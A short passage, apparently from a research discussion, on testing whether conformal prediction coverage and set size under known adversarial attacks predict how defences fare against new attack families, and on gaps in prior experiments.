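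The team could also use the same data to test whether results on known attacks predict how defences rank on new ones. If it tested 20 defences, it could check whether those with the smallest prediction sets at 90% coverage under known attacks also kept the most coverage under new ones. A clear correlation would help a defender choose between models, even without a coverage guarantee.

None of the experiments described here meets all five conditions. Zaro held out whole families and used an exact search, but did not measure prediction sets. Hu and Su measured coverage and set size, but for only one kind of attack.
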